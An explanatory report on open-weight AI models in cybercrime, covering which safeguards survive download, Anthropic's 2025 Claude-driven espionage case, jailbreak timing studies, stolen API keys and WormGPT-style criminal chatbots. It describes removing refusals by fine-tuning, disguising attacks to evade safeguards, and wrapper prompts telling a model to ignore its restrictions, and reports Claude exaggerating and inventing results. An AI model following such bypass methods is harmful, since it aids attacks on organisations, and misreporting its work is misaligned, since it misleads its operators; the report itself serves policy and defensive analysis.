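# Open-weight and self-hosted AI models in cybercrime, and the debate over releasing them

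## What open weights are, and which safeguards do not survive a download

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China have released such models, as have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. People use them for much the same work as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, which users can access over the internet but cannot download.

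Some people use open-weight models to commit crimes. The abilities that let a model repair software also help people write malware, draft fraudulent emails or look for ways into a company's network. A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse such requests, monitor customers' use and close their accounts. Publishing the weights permanently gives up most of this control. Whether the benefits of openness justify that loss is one of the longer-running disputes in AI policy.

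### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large calculation. It turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers called weights, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The developer sets the weights during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time to improve its output. Everything the model can do, from writing code to declining a request, depends on these values. Anyone who has the file of weights and a program to carry out the calculation has a working copy of the model.

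The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), sets out seven levels of access to AI models. At the first level, the public cannot use the model at all. At the next levels, people can use it through an app, then through a programming interface, and then through an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. These levels all count as closed because the weights stay with the developer or its partners. The remaining levels range from downloadable weights to the release of weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use.

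Only that far end is open source in the usual sense. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight. Everyday usage is looser. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, called them open-source in its announcement, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). The distinction hardly matters for crime, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model, and a licence that forbids misuse does not deter someone who is already breaking the law.

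A closed model also stays closed only while its developer keeps its weights secure. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards from the most capable models, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Running a model oneself

The hardware needed to run a model depends on its size. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). The small ones fit on a laptop. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a leading open model of June 2026, has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes (Newkirk, 2026, *GLM-5.2*), or about two bytes each. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a terabyte of working memory (Bell, 2026, *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*), while an ordinary laptop has a few dozen gigabytes. Storing each weight less precisely makes a model several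 times smaller, with some loss of quality. This brings mid-sized models within reach of a good home computer, but not the largest ones.

However, users do not have to own the machine that runs an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, named three places where people run these models: their own computers, general cloud services that rent out machines, and specialised companies that host popular models and charge for use. The specialised hosts know which models they are running, so a developer can sometimes arrange monitoring with them, but when a model runs on a user's own computer there is no host to arrange it with. Here, a self-hosted model means one that runs outside the developer's view on hardware the user owns, rents or has taken over from someone else.

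*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can rework a large one; and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. Skill matters less than it might seem, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, so the warning comes partly from a company that releases open weights.

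### The safeguards one by one

Provider safeguards are everything a company does to prevent misuse of a model it serves. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into measures inside the model, software added around it, and procedures such as checking who the users are. A safeguard's category largely determines what happens to it after the model is downloaded.

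**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The result is stored in the weights, so it comes with every download and doesn't depend on the developer controlling access. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make this onerous. Researchers are working on such defences, and the most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data in the first place.

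**Input and output filters** are separate programs. One checks the user's request before it reaches the model, the other checks the answer before it reaches the user, and either can block text it classifies as harmful. A provider can enforce them when every request passes through its own computers. It can also publish them alongside open weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch them on. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. They still prevent accidents, stop people who don't know how to remove them, and give honest businesses something to build on, but they don't stop a criminal with modest skill.

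With **monitoring**, the provider looks for patterns across many requests, such as one customer testing the defences of several unrelated companies. After a download, requests no longer reach the developer by default, so it cannot see them or trace a particular attack to a particular user. Developers can put hidden marks in the weights to help identify copies later, but a determined user can remove them. Monitoring closed models is also imperfect. Security engineers routinely look for flaws in software, and Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that a provider has to tell legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones when the requests may look alike.

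**Identity checks** let a provider decide who can use a model. A stronger form, known as trusted access, limits a model's most sensitive abilities to verified users such as security firms. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved applicants, but this controls only who gets the file from the developer. Meta restricted who could obtain its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode to show how hard such limits are to enforce, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. A site that distributes models could run its own checks, but it could not control who receives copies from people who have already downloaded them.

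**Bans** work by closing a user's account, and running a downloaded model doesn't require one. A company that rents out computing power can still ban a customer, but it has to notice the abuse first, and it may not know that its machine is running a language model.

**Later fixes** are a less obvious safeguard, but providers rely on them heavily. When someone finds a new way round a served model's defences, the provider can repair them for everybody at once. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The developer of an open model can also publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it, and a criminal who is content with the faulty version has no reason to.

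**Withdrawal** is the last resort, and developers cannot withdraw an open model. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed. Distribution sites can remove a model. AISI expects removal to slow the model's spread, and Bengio and colleagues consider it a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but existing copies keep working and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere.

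So six of the seven safeguards depend on the developer controlling access, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the seventh. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that an open developer has to consider adversaries before release. It can test what the most dangerous users could do with the model, withhold the weights, or choose a staged release, in which selected users get the model first and everyone else later.

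Safeguards on closed models make misuse harder but do not reliably prevent it. In a late-2025 update to the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from developers' own tests of models up to mid-2025, and it counts bypassed safeguards, not completed crimes. Someone who gets past the safeguards may still lose their account the next day.

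### Three routes to an unguarded model

A criminal who wants a model without a provider's safeguards could alter an open model, train a new one, or run an open model unchanged.

Most discussion of open weights focuses on altered models, which are copies that someone has changed so that they no longer refuse. Few users need to make one, because others already have. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the trade, counted 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, each repackaged 2.4 times on average. People who download a shared copy don't need the skill to alter a model, but they still need hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Their argument is persuasive for actors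 who must own the machines, but less so for those who can rent them or use someone else's without permission.

Criminals could avoid refusals by training a model from scratch, but almost none have reason to try. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Even Llama 2, a 2023 family of models far behind current ones, took 3.3 million hours of work by specialised chips. Kapoor and colleagues put that at about $6 million, at the early 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour. That figure excludes staff, data and failed attempts. The resulting model would be worse than a free download. Its one advantage would be that it was never trained to refuse, but an altered version of an existing model offers the same advantage for almost nothing.

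Attackers can also use a model without modifying it. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and found that safeguards mostly did not get in the way. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a finished program functions, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. The tasks were exercises, and the models might refuse more often if a request openly mentioned a victim. Still, much of an attacker's work is also done by security testers, such as writing an exploit (working code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit), and a request for an exploit need not reveal its purpose.

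This last route complicates the case for tougher refusal training. A safeguard that nobody could remove would close the first route, but it would not affect a model that complied with harmful requests from the start.

### Marginal risk

That a criminal can use an open model does not yet show that releasing it did harm. The criminal might have managed as well with a closed model, a search engine or an older hacking tool. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with these. Kapoor and colleagues made the concept central to the debate, and proposed six steps for assessing it:

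1. Identify the threat: name the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, as it would be without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

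Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They also worked through an example from computer security, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers ranged from individuals to states. The existing risk was considerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them, and because automated tools for finding flaws had existed for years. Defenders had layered protections, the same search tools, and programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find flaws, and they saw ways in which language models could help defenders. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

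That verdict dates from February 2024 and concerns the models of the time. Its stated assumptions were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions needed checking again by 2026. In April of that year, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, and it estimated the capability lag, the time before an open model matches a closed one, at four to seven months. The six steps remain usable because they were meant for repeated use, but the 2024 conclusion cannot be assumed to still hold.

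The added risk from an open model also depends on what it is compared with. The model may add little to what other open models offer but a good deal to what a well-guarded closed model offers, and a developer can honestly report either figure. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with both open and closed models. They gave the added harm more weight than in earlier releases because so little can be done after publication. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large one, because every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

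Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their steps as a complete rule for release, because the steps leave out its substantial benefits. Open weights let researchers study advanced models without a large budget, let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own machines, let speakers of neglected languages adapt models that developers would never have adapted for them, and let defenders run the models too.

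### An illustration of what safeguards add

Some simple arithmetic shows how open models and provider safeguards affect each other. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary.

Suppose an attack costs *A* with a closed model that has no safeguards. The sum includes the attacker's time as well as any fees. Safeguards add *S*, in the form of failed attempts, lost accounts, false identities and delay. Carrying out the same attack with an open model costs *O*, which covers machines, setting up, and the extra work that a weaker model leaves to its user. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route and pays the lower of *A* + *S* and *O*. Without safeguards the attacker would have paid the lower of *A* and *O*. The difference is what the safeguards achieve:

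- if *O* is greater than *A*, safeguards add min(*S*, *O* − *A*), that is, whichever of the two is smaller;
- otherwise they add nothing, because the attacker would have used the open model anyway.

Take *A* = 100 and *S* = 400, so that the guarded closed model costs 500.

| Open route (*O*) | Attacker pays without safeguards | Attacker pays with safeguards | Safeguards add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
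| 250 | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

At *O* = 250, the safeguards add 400 to the cost of an attack for anyone who faces them, but they raise the attacker's actual cost by only 150 because the attacker switches to the open model. If the provider doubled *S* to 800, the increase would still be 150. At *O* = 120, the same safeguards raise the cost by 20.

Small reductions in the cost of the open route, *O*, can also add up to a worrying total. If thirteen open releases in a row each lowered *O* by 10, none would look important beside the one before, but together they would take it from 250 to 120 and remove most of what the safeguards were adding.

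In this model, both routes lead to the same result. If no open model can do the job, *O* is in effect infinite and the safeguards count in full, so they matter most for abilities that only closed models have. *O* also differs between attackers. It may be very low for a gang that already has technicians and hacked servers, while a beginner with a laptop may find even a shared altered model awkward to use, so a safeguard that doesn't hinder the gang can still be a serious obstacle to the beginner. Electricity and chips may be the smaller part of the total. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison. The calculation also omits one benefit of safeguards. Attackers who use a served model leave records with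 the provider, which can warn victims or help the police, but the developer gets no such records when an attacker runs a model on a private machine.

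## What safeguards on a closed model cost an attacker: the case of Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that a hacking group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Because Claude is a closed model, the group's requests had passed through Anthropic's service, and the company could use its records to reconstruct much of what happened. Its report is one of the more detailed public accounts of an AI-assisted attack.

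### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

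The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the model write and run programs by itself. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operator approved moving from surveying to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

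Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a preliminary estimate at a December 2025 hearing that Claude had replaced a ten-person team working under one manager (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's online summary originally overstated the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

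The attackers evaded Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged the activity in mid-September 2025, which Graham testified was within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Staff began to investigate, and over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the group's accounts may therefore have kept working for about three weeks after the attacks began.

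The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams for longer operations. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove a back door from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have done more good than the bans.

The safeguards also made extra work for the group before it was caught. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers ran a large network of accounts and hid where their traffic came from. Spies hide their traffic anyway, but the group would not have needed the accounts if it had run a model on its own machines. The operators also had to check what Claude told them, though not because of the safeguards. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not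 work or presenting public information as a discovery.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security specialists objected almost at once. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated Anthropic's paper "90% Flex 10% Value".

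Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those partners, but outsiders cannot check the account or its attribution of the attack to China. For the attribution, Anthropic cited technical traces, the choice of targets and the operators' habits, including keeping Chinese office hours and taking Chinese holidays off. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

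Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done just as well. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work does not measure how much Claude added, because ordinary scanning software also does most of the work of a scan. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the operation.

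Seven months later, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to compare GTG-1002 with other users the company had banned. The group had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of users Anthropic rated as medium risk. It stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques together and choose the next step without waiting for an operator. The comparison supports both Beaumont's point that the methods were familiar and Anthropic's that the degree of automation was new.

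Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use Claude at all. Such a group could run a private model, and a large American provider was likely to notice its activity. Saade suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham argued that American models were the best available because export controls had limited China's supply of advanced chips. His explanation suits Anthropic, which campaigns for those controls, but it is simpler because it doesn't assume that the spies wanted publicity. If Graham is right, the group judged in 2025 that Claude was worth the extra trouble and the risk of discovery. An attacker choosing today would have much better open models as alternatives.

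### How much work it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure the barrier directly by timing how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested, but the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times for a similar comparison as ten minutes and seven hours.

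The 40-fold increase is for biological misuse, not hacking. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. Safeguards improve when companies put engineering work into them, and the difference in times suggests that they have put much of that work into biology.

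Hacking is also harder to guard against, because honest and malicious requests can look alike. A provider can refuse most questions about making a biological virus more dangerous without inconveniencing many customers, but refusing most questions about software flaws would inconvenience many. The seven-hour figure may therefore not apply to hacking, and for some models the time may be closer to ten minutes.

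Even seven hours is not much for a criminal gang or an intelligence service, which can reuse a universal jailbreak until the provider finds and fixes it, though a beginner may lack the skill to find one. The timings also exclude the chance that the provider later notices the misuse and closes the account, so they understate the difference between closed and open models, which is already large. Davies put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

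The difference was larger in a 2026 comparison by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and to Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. GLM-5.2's safeguards also hardly interfered with AISI's tests.

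The comparison shows how the models responded to a tester's requests, but not how long Claude would have resisted someone determined to deceive it, which AISI's timings measure. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability, but for hacking that judgement rests on incomplete results from Claude.

Claude's behaviour is also weak evidence about closed models in general. The UK government's summary of AISI's results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, noted that protection still varied between companies. The Next Web also reported that in 2026 tests FAR.AI, another nonprofit, used hundreds of different universal jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of two other closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Both companies can fix the models they host, but in the meantime an attacker whom Claude turns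 away can try Grok or Gemini. That attacker only has to get past the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for the job.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker can also use a closed model through someone else's account. A company that builds Claude into its software gets an API key, a long code that the software sends with every request so that Anthropic knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests too. Developers often publish keys by accident, inside apps or in public code, and criminals search for them constantly.

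Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, lists three benefits of a stolen key to a thief: it can be sold, it provides computing power at the victim's expense, and it makes an attack look like the work of the key's owner. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist mixed the campaign's requests with the owners' normal traffic and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic itself.

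Other providers have the same problem. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, supplied partly by attacks on badly secured open-source AI tools. It explains that criminals want these keys because they struggle to develop their own models and need a steady supply of keys to misuse commercial ones on a large scale.

Brokers sell stolen keys to discount resellers, who replace each key when it stops working. Buyers cannot be sure what they are getting. Anthropic found one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details. A criminal who buys from such a group also lets it see everything he sends to the model.

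Stolen access weakens some safeguards much more than others. Identity checks fail because the provider has checked the customer, not the attacker. Bans are much less effective when the attacker has another key ready, and they interrupt an innocent customer's business. But the model's refusal training still applies, the provider's filters still run, and its records still include the attacker's requests, though under the customer's name.

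### Restricted access

A provider can avoid much of this by withholding its models' most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers. Someone who steals a customer's key then gets only the abilities that customer had, and the provider does not have to judge from a request's wording whether the sender is honest. Restricted access is therefore the strongest safeguard available for a closed model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues describe models of this kind as able to find and exploit software flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic was both the model's seller and the main source of claims about its power, so an outside check was useful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are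 Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

Anthropic released a model of the same class to general customers on 9 June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards on Fable 5 that passed some requests to a weaker model. That month, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's most capable models now blocked some activities in real time, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Security staff could apply to a verification programme for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do.

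Anthropic found no malicious hacking on any Fable or Mythos model up to August 2026, and all the hacking cases it described involved its less powerful models. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a pre-release version of Claude. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

There are reasons for caution, however. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period, few organisations had Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. The attackers also did a great deal of damage without these models. Each organisation with special access also gives criminals another chance to steal that access, and Anthropic says they already target its partners, outside testers and trusted-access programmes for this reason.

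The burden on honest users is harder to measure. A defender outside Project Glasswing had to wait about two months for a comparable model, and then got one that might route a legitimate security question to a weaker system. Verification takes time, and small organisations are probably the least likely to have staff who know how to apply. SaferAI, whose test went unfinished, was a legitimate user that Claude turned away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a 2026 breach. Restrictions limit how many defenders can use AI, and Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, argued at the congressional hearing that defenders far outnumber attackers but must start using AI themselves to benefit from that advantage.

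A two-month head start is long enough to be useful to defenders. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, gave the House Committee on Homeland Security figures from Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches. Organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully repaired only about 54% of them. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of flaws on the US government's priority list in a median of five days. Those with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools, but organisations outside the programme benefit only if they install the repairs.

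### Stopping, delaying and exposing

A safeguard can stop an attack, delay it or expose the attacker. The evidence differs a good deal between these effects.

There is some evidence that safeguards stop attackers, but most of it concerns individual requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week for its intrusion work. Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules, and Google later disabled the group's accounts. Google cannot tell from its records whether the group got the same tools elsewhere. The failed attempts to access a pre-release Claude are better evidence, since no other model would have satisfied that attacker.

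The trend is the opposite for models that anyone can use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the method behind the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, used their own scoring system and acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise. Even so, the safeguards on ordinary Claude models were not keeping serious attackers away.

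**Delay** is well established in the laboratory, where AISI has timed it. How much it helps in a real attack depends on when it comes. An attacker who spends seven hours on a jailbreak starts the campaign a day later, but may then work at full speed. By 2026 some of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated took two or three hours from start to finish. A provider that needs two weeks to notice an attacker, as Anthropic did in 2025, will therefore usually be too late to protect the first victims, though it may still protect later ones.

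Exposure is the best-documented effect of these safeguards on attackers. Anthropic could warn victims of the 2025 campaign because it had the attackers' requests. It learned even more about a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations in 2026. It identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and found that one was being interviewed for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. A victim's own logs would rarely reveal such details. Exposure is a weaker deterrent for people who work for their own government, but it still helps the organisations they attack.

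The published cases include only attacks that providers noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. Exposure also depends on attackers using models that someone monitors. Graham made this point to the House Committee on Homeland Security about Chinese models that might one day match American ones: "We simply won't see the attacks coming." The same is true of any capable model that an attacker can download. This creates a difficulty for providers, because each refusal gives an attacker another reason to switch to an open model.

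## WormGPT and its successors: what criminals' own chatbots run on

Criminals can try to buy a chatbot made for crime instead of fighting a provider's safeguards. Sellers have advertised these chatbots since 2023, usually as models without restrictions and sometimes as models they built themselves. The product could be the seller's own model, an open model, or a wrapper, a program that passes the customer's questions to someone else's commercial service with instructions meant to defeat its refusals. The buyer may not notice any difference, but a provider that detects a wrapper can shut it down.

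### The original WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, as an alternative to ChatGPT for people with illegal plans. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the journalist Brian Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid and that the service ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 (Krebs on Security, 2023). With 6 billion weights, GPT-J is small enough to run on a good home computer. He also said that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, apart from a large dataset.

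The dataset was therefore the only part of the product that a customer could not get for free. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the maker claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential material that allegedly included malware, exploit descriptions and phishing templates. Outsiders have had little chance to check this claim. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT for *Malla*, the first systematic study of criminal chatbots, but never received access. The same happened with two competitors, and other buyers reported similar experiences.

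Lin and colleagues did find two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. They received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The number of payments is well short of 200 customers, though some may have paid earlier or by other means. The maker announced the end of the project on 8 August, the day Krebs published his article, and blamed the press coverage, but payments continued for another five weeks.

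By then WormGPT also had safeguards. Its maker told Krebs that he had blocked ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and was working on blocking fake-invoice emails. He still advertised the service to malware writers. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a review that called WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and found it as restrictive as ChatGPT.

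### Services that depended on OpenAI

Lin and colleagues found 14 criminal chatbot services in 2023 and obtained nine. They read the source code where the seller supplied it and otherwise examined the traffic between the chatbot and its servers. Three of the nine used jailbreak prompts. Four, including one of those three, ran on OpenAI models (two on GPT-3.5 and two on older ones), and another two showed signs of doing so. Only one appeared to use a modified open model, a version of Meta's Llama 2.

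Because of this dependence, three of the criminal services stopped working when OpenAI retired its older models on 4 January 2024 as a routine product change. By March only four of the nine were still available. A downloaded open model could not have been lost in this way, but few sellers seem to have thought it worth the extra work. Their products were cheap to make and sold for between $5 and $199, compared with $399 for one ready-made piece of malware.

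### Grok, Mixtral and a seller who will not say

After the first WormGPT closed, other sellers took over the name. Simonovich (2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*), working for the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of these products and questioned each chatbot until it revealed its system prompt, the standing instructions written by its seller.

Replies from the chatbot advertised in February 2025 named Grok, xAI's commercial model, as the model it ran on, and its instructions were to disregard Grok's restrictions. A few days later the seller added an instruction not to reveal the instructions, but Simonovich obtained the new version too. The other product, advertised in October 2024 through a channel with about 7,500 members, had instructions not to answer like the standard version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its replies also included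 technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

Language models are unreliable when asked which model they are, so the instructions are better evidence than the chatbots' answers. A seller has no reason to write instructions for a model he isn't using. Simonovich thought the second seller had probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but the leaked text could not confirm it. The instructions also don't show whose computers the model runs on. The seller may have rented access to Mixtral from a hosting company, which could ban him much as xAI could ban the other seller.

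CyberScoop described such products as usually built from open models and other tools, which fits the Mixtral chatbot but not the Grok one.

Another seller began advertising WormGPT 4 in late September 2025. Its makers neither confirm nor deny that they have their own model. Unit 42 tested the chatbot and got a ransom note and a working script that encrypted files, but did not establish what produced them. Unit 42 also examined a free rival, whose maker claims to have built a custom model. That claim is open to doubt because setup often took less than five minutes, which is fast for a program that includes a large model, and because an update from the maker to his users mentioned work involving Grok and Claude.

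Xanthorox is the clearest example of a product that did not match its advertising. Its seller offered a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that would write malware and phishing messages by itself. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, joined together with open-source software. At least some of its customers' requests had therefore been going to Google, which disabled the accounts behind the service.

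| Product | Seller's claim | What it ran on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, June 2023 | Unrestricted, with a large dataset of its own | GPT-J, an open model, by the maker's account | Krebs on Security |
| WormGPT, October 2024 | Unrestricted | Mixtral, an open model | Simonovich |
| WormGPT, February 2025 | Unrestricted | Grok, a commercial service | Simonovich |
| WormGPT 4, September 2025 | "AI without boundaries" | Unknown | Unit 42 |
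| Xanthorox, reported February 2026 | Custom-built, private and self-hosted | Gemini and other commercial services | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

None of these investigations found a model that a criminal seller had trained from scratch, which is unsurprising given the cost. The proportion of open models to wrappers is harder to judge. Google could expose Xanthorox because the traffic passed through Google's systems, so wrappers are probably overrepresented among the products investigators have identified.

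A wrapper also lets the seller find a jailbreak once and spread the expense over many customers, who need no skill of their own. The original WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, suggest that researchers could track how well safeguards work by the prices of services that make forbidden images. By the same measure, safeguards on text have become cheaper to avoid, but this assumes that the products do what their sellers promise. Cisco Talos warned, in an announcement carried by Zawya, that a good number of criminal "AI tools" are scams on other criminals.

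### Self-hosting on the forums

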